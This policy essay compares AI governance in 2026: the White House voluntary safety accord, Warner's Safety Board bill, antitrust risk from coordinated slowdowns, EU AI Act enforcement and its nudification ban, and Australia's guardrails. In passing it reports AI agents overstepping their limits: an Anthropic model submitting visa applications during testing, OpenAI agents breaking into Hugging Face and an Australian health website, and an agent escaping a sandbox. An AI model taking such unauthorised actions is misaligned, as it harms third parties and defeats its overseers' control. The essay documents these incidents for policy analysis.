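The signatories face no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. When reporters asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers.

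If a signatory told customers it was complying with the accord while its auditor did no work, a state attorney general could still sue it for deception, as California's has sued OpenAI.

The accord also has a weaker link to future law than the 2023 commitments, which named future regulation as their end point. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the new wording is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord sets no deadline and states no intention to legislate. It is a very tentative version of the bridge argument, since the signatories don't claim that enforceable standards will follow.

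Congress could fairly easily turn the four layers into law. A statute could keep the controls, the checking team, the auditor and the board committee, and also let officials read the audits and fine companies that ignore them. This would be the kind of management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum prefer, and six leading companies have already agreed that its contents are reasonable.

### What the companies and the government have done since

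For most of October and November, the visible activity came from the government. Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested, according to the State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

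The task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such a warning would normally mean little without a law behind it, but companies may take this one more seriously than anything in the 2023 commitments because the government had already made one developer withdraw its models in June.

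On 3 December officials met the six signatories and agreed the deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor doesn't report until 2028 or never reports at all.

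Two of the other promises also require less than they appear to. The companies have to put "minimum internal standards" in place by the end of January, but each company writes its own, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits each company only to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January.

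The deadlines are still an improvement, since the accord had none in September and the 2023 commitments set none either. Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31, and a company that misses the date will have to explain why to a task force it has good reasons to stay on good terms with.

By early December, more than two months after the accord was signed, there was no public evidence that it had changed how any company trained, tested or released a model. OpenAI made costly changes in 2026, including making monitoring compulsory and shelving a model, but it announced them before the accord or around the same time.

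The federal government meets only some of Liu's three conditions for turning soft law into hard law. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation could support a binding rule, and the government has leverage through contracts and export controls. But it has no transition plan, and Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation.

### Warner's AI Safety Board bill

While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. Frontier developers would have to implement safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within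 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

| | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Not among the four layers | At least 45 days, compulsory |
| Who sets the safety standards | No binding standards | Each company | The AI Safety Board |
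| Who checks | Government reviewers | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | The AI Safety Board |
| Can the government enforce it? | No | No | Yes |

The order lets a developer choose whether to give the government 30 days for review, two days or none, while the bill would require at least 45 days.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without the usual steps unless a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

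Cruz said that he shared concerns about AI safety but that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States was in a race with China.

Some of this is persuasive. The June episode showed how much a department could harm a company without explaining its criteria, and Warner's bill would give the same department more power. But the bill would also require the board to write down its standards, which the Commerce Department didn't have to do in June. Independent judges could review the board's decisions without replacing the board. However good its contents were, the bill was easy to criticize as hasty because it hadn't yet received a number and was offered through a procedure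 that skips committee debate.

Cruz's point about state laws matters because a weak federal standard that overrode SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois would leave the country with less enforceable law than before. Warner's proposal would be a considerable gain over SB 53 because it lets an outside body set the requirements, but a federal law modelled on the accord could be a loss if it also overrode state law.

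### Whether the accord displaced a law

The White House released a voluntary substitute on the same day that a senator blocked a binding bill, and the timing looks suspicious. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, this kind of scheme weakened support for strict regulation.

But Congress had made no progress for weeks. The bill most likely to become law in 2026 dealt with catastrophic risk, and Cruz was negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. Four days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as opposed to regulation.

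*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill on the morning of 29 September, hours before the White House released the accord. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said the earliest chance was the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. The accord can't have caused a stalemate that was already public, although senators may have known the White House was preparing something.

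The next day, Cruz also blocked a bill from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). None of the accord's four layers covers deepfake lawsuits, and Roll Call's account of Cruz's objection to Warner's bill doesn't mention the accord. He seems to have been willing to block AI bills whether or not a voluntary scheme addressed the same problem.

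The evidence for displacement is better in the House. When reporters asked Speaker Mike Johnson about regulation, he pledged that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but committed to no legislation. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" with its "robust internal controls", which is very close to offering a voluntary scheme as a reason not to legislate. The accord gave him a better answer for reporters, but he might have done nothing without it, since he also said that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI were obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

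Congress also had some momentum to lose. In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. On the day of the accord, Hawley called in the Washington Post for mandatory testing of models before deployment. Congress also had other drafts to work from. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had produced a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework, as Khan (2026) records in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

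The accord therefore mostly filled a gap that Congress would have left anyway, at least until the election. It may do more to delay legislation afterwards. If the companies hire their auditors on time, opponents of a bill can say that the industry is already arranging its own audits. Supporters can answer that companies already paying for auditors would lose little if the law required them. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, seemed to favour a middle course. He wanted the industry to work out which "self-imposed regs" it could operate within, perhaps with some form of certification, and thought state legislatures could learn from the process.

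### Arguments for and against the accord

Supporters of the accord disagree about how much it settles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu says Sacks treated the accord as "mission accomplished". Zuckerberg told reporters, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," and both he and Amodei called it a start. If Sacks is right, the accord is a substitute for law, while Zuckerberg's and Amodei's comments at least leave room for it to be a bridge to enforceable standards.

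The administration's position is closer to Sacks's. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This approach has practical advantages. The government got six competitors to accept outside auditors in one day, which would have taken Congress months at best. It can also revise the arrangement quickly, as it did in December, and nobody can challenge a voluntary promise in court for exceeding an agency's powers.

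Cato, which objected to the government's unchecked power over AI companies, likes the accord better. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. His support for the accord is consistent with his objection to government power if the companies were free to refuse. But they signed less than four months after the government had made one of them withdraw its best models, which raises doubts about how free they were. A scheme can put pressure on the companies that join it even when it has too little legal force to protect the public.

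Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the voluntary approach. He told NPR that reducing AI's harms would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and a fundamental change in the race between developers. He said that the race leads companies to make unsafe decisions and that the American public suffers the consequences. The accord contains no measures to slow the race, so a company can have all four layers in place and still release a risky model early because a rival is about to launch.

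Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

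Evidence against Schatz's argument came the same day, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Such a delay is costly, and no law required it. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who want a return as much as public shareholders do, so the pressure Schatz described remained.

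Pascal's point about the race is the hardest for the accord's supporters to answer, because a board that stops a launch on its auditors' advice may lose customers to a rival. The obvious remedy is for all the companies to agree to slow down together, but American competition law is an obstacle to such an agreement.

### The antitrust suit over an AI slowdown

On 18 September, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026). All four companies then joined the accord.

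The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The classic example is rivals agreeing to produce less so they can charge more. An agreement to develop AI more slowly looks similar to subscribers, who keep paying the same monthly fee but get a better model later than they would have under competition.

The subscribers will probably have trouble proving an agreement. Companies may lawfully do the same thing at the same time if each decides for itself, and chief executives are allowed to say in public that the industry should slow down. Three situations show where the line roughly falls:

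- A developer postpones a launch for six months because its own tests went badly. This is lawful, even if two rivals independently do the same.
- Three developers agree that none of them will launch for six months. This is an agreement to limit output, and the companies could face lawsuits over it.
- A law requires all developers to wait until an inspector has tested their models. Each company obeys the law, so it doesn't need an agreement with the others.

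Good intentions may not protect the companies in the second case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself threatened public safety, and left it to Congress to make exceptions. AI developers could argue that a pause to fix a dangerous model is different from a ban on price competition, but they couldn't be sure of winning. A successful private plaintiff can also recover three times its losses, which is an alarming prospect for companies with millions of subscribers.

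The suit makes some existing safety pledges look riskier, especially those that make a pause depend on what competitors do. Such a pledge is a reasonable response to competition, but a plaintiff's lawyer could describe it as an invitation to form a cartel.

The accord carries much less risk because each company promises to supervise its own models and none promises to hold back a product. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. Those meetings should be safe if they cover topics such as how to monitor an agent during training. Discussing release dates would be riskier. The presence of government officials would not by itself make an unlawful agreement lawful.

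Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may have meant different kinds of work. Companies can share many test methods under existing law, but a joint pause is much harder to arrange without legal protection. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

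Their caution is understandable, because rival companies could use a safety exemption as cover for keeping out new competitors or raising prices. Guidance would help companies share information about dangerous model behaviour, but it couldn't authorise an agreement that the law forbids. Voluntary governance is therefore weakest where competition does the most damage. Six companies can each promise to hire an auditor, but to be certain that none gains by launching first, they need Congress to require the same delay of everyone.

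## The European Union: binding law first, details and deadlines later

The European Union started with a binding AI law, passed in 2024, that covers every developer selling in its market. It left much of the technical detail for later. Some of that detail is still missing, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that depend on it most.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added those during negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The law firm CMS sets out the main ones and the changes the EU made in 2026.

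| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
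| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

"High-risk" systems include software for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts. Providers will have to manage risks, test their systems, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were the core of the Commission's original plan for the Act, and they will be the last to apply.

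### Why the technical standards ran late

The Act requires high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It leaves the details of what level is appropriate and how to measure it to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations. The national organisations nominate the experts who draft the standards, and many of those experts work for companies.

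Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do get a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities have to assume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence otherwise. A company that doesn't follow the standard has the same legal duty but has to justify its own method. The maker of the hiring software could therefore run a recognised test, or design its own and persuade a regulator that it is good enough.

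The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023, before legislators had settled the text of the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed it. They work by consensus among national delegations, then put their drafts out for comment and a vote. They also couldn't simply adopt existing standards, since ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act covers a product's effects on people's safety and rights.

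The standards "were not going to be ready in time" for August 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* also mentions unfinished guidelines from the Commission and unfinished systems for assessing products. National governments had until August 2025 to set up the authorities that will enforce most of the high-risk rules, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

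The late standards count against Mueller and Yoo's claim that private standards adapt faster than law. Legislators had finished the Act by 2024, and two years later private standards bodies were still working on the details. Mueller and Yoo could reply that these standards were slow because they carry legal weight. A company that dislikes a voluntary standard can ignore it, but a harmonised standard affects who has to prove what to a regulator, so everyone involved has a reason to argue over the wording. This is probably right, and it suggests that private standards take longer to write as they become more useful for enforcement.

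### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments proposed on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member states agreed on it in May 2026, and it became law in July. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* notes that the EU published it nine days before the first large set of high-risk duties would have started. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for AI inside products.

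The delay was partly a practical response to missing standards and partly a concession to businesses that wanted more time. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation and ban 'nudification'* (2026) describes the package as part of an agenda to make Europe more competitive. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

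In the most important change to the proposal, Parliament insisted on and won fixed start dates for the high-risk duties, for the sake of "predictability and legal certainty". The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

Companies employ many of the people who write the standards. If the law starts only when the standards are finished, a company can delay it by prolonging an argument in a drafting committee. With a fixed date, slow drafting hurts the companies, because they will have to comply in December 2027 with or without a standard to follow. The White House commitments had no such date.

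Fixed dates can still move, of course. August 2026 was a fixed date too.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

General-purpose models got a faster substitute for missing standards. Under the Act, all providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier SB 53 example took 6 × 10^25 calculations in the first stage of training, which is six times the EU's threshold but below California's.

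The EU arranged for a code of practice to explain how companies can meet these duties. Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice* reports that drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, among them AI developers, academics and campaign groups. Independent experts chaired the work and wrote three drafts. The final version came out in July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the duties began. The drafters finished in ten months despite the large group and the new subject, perhaps because the chairs could settle disputes without waiting for national delegations to agree.

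The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. It resembles the frontier safety frameworks that companies had already published, but sets more minimum requirements. A company that signs it has to:

- assess each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation
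- decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and hold a model back if it exceeds that level
- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified people
- protect the model's weights against hackers and disloyal employees
- give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model by the time of its release
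- report serious incidents within deadlines that range from two to 15 days.

The Code requires considerably more than California's SB 53. Companies must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days, while SB 53 counts such a theft as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators also can't comply with the Code just by saying so. But the company still chooses how much risk is acceptable, so the Code partly shares SB 53's main weakness.

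A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets its legal duties. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard brings, but it gives the company and the regulator an agreed list to work through. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. EUbusiness reports that in the first year the AI Office planned to help providers comply, "in particular those who adhere to" the Code.

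By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about 20 other, mostly smaller companies had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

| | OpenAI and other full signatories | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | All that apply to its models | The same | The same |
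| How it shows that it complies | Through the Code | Through the Code for safety, by its own means for the rest | By its own means |
| Maximum fine for breaching the duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The same | The same |

The features in the first and last rows distinguish the Code from a voluntary commitment. A company that stayed out of the White House commitments in 2023 had made no promise to break. Meta stayed out of the Code but still has every legal duty, and it lost the simplest way to show that it complies. The AI Office has acted on that basis. In its first formal questions, it assumed that providers had either signed the Code or were "complying with its three chapters another way", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers.

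The Code also gives voluntary practice a better route into law than the American cases did. Companies invented safety frameworks, outsiders helped turn them into a more demanding text, and an existing statute provided the enforcer and the fines.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

For the first year, nobody could fine a company for ignoring these duties. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, access models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The earlier calculation assumed a 20% chance of getting caught and $100 million in other losses, such as cancelled contracts, if that happened. Under those assumptions, a $50 million safeguard is worth its cost only if the fine is at least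 $150 million, since 20% of $250 million is $50 million. A 3% fine reaches €150 million for a company with €5 billion in turnover, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The powers took effect about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the breach from a company's blog post. OpenAI may not have broken a deadline, since it went public a day after linking its agents to the breach. But his complaint fairly describes how little the regulator could see for itself.

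The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). In an interview summarised in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, explained that some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

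On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for AI providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with particular incidents.

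By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of and who evaluates them from outside. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

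California mostly works from what companies choose to write. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, could read the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered, decide they weren't enough, and ask again with the possibility of a fine.

It is less certain that the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. It fits the Hugging Face breach rather well, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI had never meant to release. But the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and including them would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though it would be odd to call an escape from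 a sandbox a real-world test. If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap as SB 53.

The office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, or about one person for each company that received a request in August. According to Lawfare, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

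According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and other groups have since written to EU leaders to ask for full enforcement. They point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as safety test results. The office has the legal right to do this, which American regulators mostly lack. But up to late November, its only reported actions against individual developers were to ask them questions, and a 36-person unit can't repeat many of a large developer's tests.

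### Grok and the ban on nudification apps

While the high-risk rules slipped, the EU wrote one new rule quickly. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. X at first blamed its users for what they had typed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. By mid-January it had changed its safeguards and said users could no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. But Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, reported that on 15 January users across Europe could still make pictures of real people in bikinis.

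xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice the summer before. This made no visible difference, which is not very surprising, because sexual images are not among the four dangers that every signatory must assess.

Regulators opened inquiries into X almost immediately under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the EU's data protection law. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* describes the episode as a test of existing law. The Commission had already fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act at the end of 2025, partly for keeping public data from researchers. Although that fine was for different conduct, the episode shows that a company can release a product with weak guardrails despite enforceable duties and a recent penalty.

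Existing law also covered such images only indirectly, as a matter of privacy or transparency. Members of the European Parliament from the centre-right to the far left called for an outright ban. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the Omnibus through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the Omnibus was a chance to fill a gap in the law. Parliament added a ban to its version in March, and governments agreed to one in May.

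The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

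The ban covers both apps made for this purpose and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second category matters for a general chatbot like Grok. xAI could previously strengthen or weaken Grok's filter as it liked, but now needs the filter to sell the product in the EU.

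Voluntary rules against these images already existed but were weak. Hugging Face forbids non-consensual sexual images on its platform, but the research group AI Forensics audited apps that users host there and found that only 3% moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. The new law is also limited, according to the same report, because banning an app leaves the underlying model online for other apps to use.

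On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites research for Green members of the European Parliament which found that the ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member who had been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

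One day is too short to judge enforcement, and the Commission had at least asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Going through large companies makes sense because the sites themselves may be hard to punish. For small and medium-sized businesses, the Act caps the fine at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. A site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000 (7%), and only if an authority could find its owners and make them pay.

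### Why one rule took months and the others years

The ban was published as law less than seven months after the public outcry and began to apply after eleven months. If the new date holds, the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems will begin to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

The comparison is a little too favorable to the ban, because legislators could build on existing law. They added two paragraphs to an Act that already had a list of prohibited practices, a scale of fines and a set of authorities, and they did so through an amending package that was already on its way through Parliament. Without the Act, the ban would have taken much longer. The postponement also helped, because the package existed mainly to deliver it.

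The ban was also easier to write. Most people can recognise a sexual image of somebody who didn't agree to it, and because no such image is acceptable, no technical committee has to set a threshold. The high-risk rules allow useful products and try to make them good enough, so somebody has to define "good enough" for hiring software, exam marking and border control. The ban was easier politically too, because few companies wanted to defend nudification, while employers, banks and device makers could argue openly against the cost of the high-risk rules.

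For a general image generator, though, the ban runs into the same difficulty as the high-risk rules. If users make a million attempts to undress somebody and a filter stops 95% of them, 50,000 images still get through. The Commission hasn't settled whether that filter counts as a reasonable safety measure, which is the sort of question that has held up the standards. Its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The EU wrote the ban quickly partly by leaving such questions for later, as it had with the high-risk rules.

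### Whether the delays show that law can't keep pace

Critics of AI regulation can draw heavily on this record. The 2021 draft missed general-purpose models, the Commission got its powers over them just after the first serious incident, and hiring software may work quite differently by the time the rules for it take effect. If the EU can't keep up, even with a large bureaucracy and a finished statute, companies' own guardrails may be the only protection anyone has in the meantime.

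But most of the delay had little to do with how fast AI was developing. Governments were late to name authorities, which requires an official decision but no technical insight. The standards bodies were slow because they work by consensus. The rules for general-purpose models, the fastest-moving technology the Act covers, have kept to their timetable, even though legislators added them last. These facts suggest that poor preparation and opposition from business delayed the high-risk rules more than unpredictable technology did.

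Defenders of the Act also argue that a duty with a fixed date changes what companies do before it applies. The best evidence is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, three months before the Commission could fine anyone. Its four risk categories are the four that the Code of Practice names, including loss of control, which OpenAI's older voluntary framework apparently left out. But the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing the tiers it had promised, so the duty may have changed OpenAI's documents before it changed its testing.

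Other evidence is weaker. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-made content by the time the transparency rules began. But companies had already kept their promise on labelling better than any other White House commitment, so many of them would probably have done it anyway. Nine of the ten biggest nudification sites apparently did nothing in response to the political deal, despite nearly seven months' notice. Advance notice seems to work on companies that have customers, offices and a reputation to lose in Europe, but hardly at all on operators who never expect to deal with a regulator.

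Postponement can also weaken the incentive for companies that would have prepared on time. Suppose that two firms sell hiring software and that complying costs €3 million a year. One was ready for August 2026, while the other bet on a delay. Over the extra 16 months, the second firm saves 16/12 × €3 million = €4 million, and the first learns that preparing on time was a mistake. Both now have to decide how seriously to take the new deadline of December 2027. If CEN and CENELEC finish the standards early enough for companies to use them, the EU will find it much harder to justify another delay, which could help persuade both firms to prepare.

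## Australia's ten guardrails: a voluntary standard meant to become mandatory

Australia planned from the start to move from voluntary to binding AI rules. On 5 September 2024 the government published ten voluntary guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI, together with a proposal to make nearly the same list compulsory in high-risk settings. Fifteen months later it dropped that proposal. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website, it announced binding rules for a different and much smaller group of companies.

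The government called both lists guardrails. Companies could ignore the voluntary list, but the proposed mandatory list would have become an enforceable standard once a law set a penalty and appointed a body to enforce it.

### The two lists

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) and its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), have nine guardrails in common. An organisation should:

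1. make somebody accountable for its AI and publish how this works
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect its systems and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test its AI before release and monitor it afterwards
5. keep meaningful human control
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI has helped decide something about them
7. let people challenge decisions that affect them
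8. share information about risks with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders could use to check compliance

The tenth guardrail in the voluntary list called for organisations to consult the people their AI affects, while the tenth in the mandatory list required a conformity assessment, which is a check that the organisation meets the other nine, and a certificate showing that it does. The proposal allowed for developers to do some of these assessments themselves. Companies following the voluntary standard could therefore practise nearly all the mandatory requirements in advance, but not the conformity assessment.

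The mandatory list would have covered uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, that could seriously harm people's rights, health, safety or legal position. It would also have covered the most capable general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

Companies were meant to follow the guardrails voluntarily before the law required them to. Conventus Law (2024) explained that the voluntary standard would position organisations for "a smoother transition once the mandatory requirements come into effect". The law firm MinterEllison, in *Responsible use of AI*, advised organisations to start following the voluntary list to prepare for "forthcoming regulation". The plan was more developed than the White House's in 2023 because Australian companies could read a draft of the rules they were meant to prepare for.

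But the government hadn't decided what kind of law would contain those rules. It offered three routes:

- **Amend existing laws one by one.** The rules for medical devices would get guardrails for medical AI, for example, and the current regulator would enforce them. This uses regulators who know their industries, but it is slow and can leave gaps between sectors.
- **Pass a framework law.** One statute would define high risk and the guardrails, and Parliament would amend other laws so that existing regulators could enforce them. The definitions would be consistent, but enforcement would reach only as far as those regulators' powers.
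- **Pass an Australian AI Act.** A single law would apply across the economy, probably with its own regulator. This would leave the fewest gaps but could duplicate existing duties.

### How the mandatory list disappeared

The government had been consulting on AI since March 2022, according to a ministerial submission by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The new consultation lasted four weeks, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October 2024 (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024). In November a Senate committee recommended the third route, a dedicated law for the whole economy.

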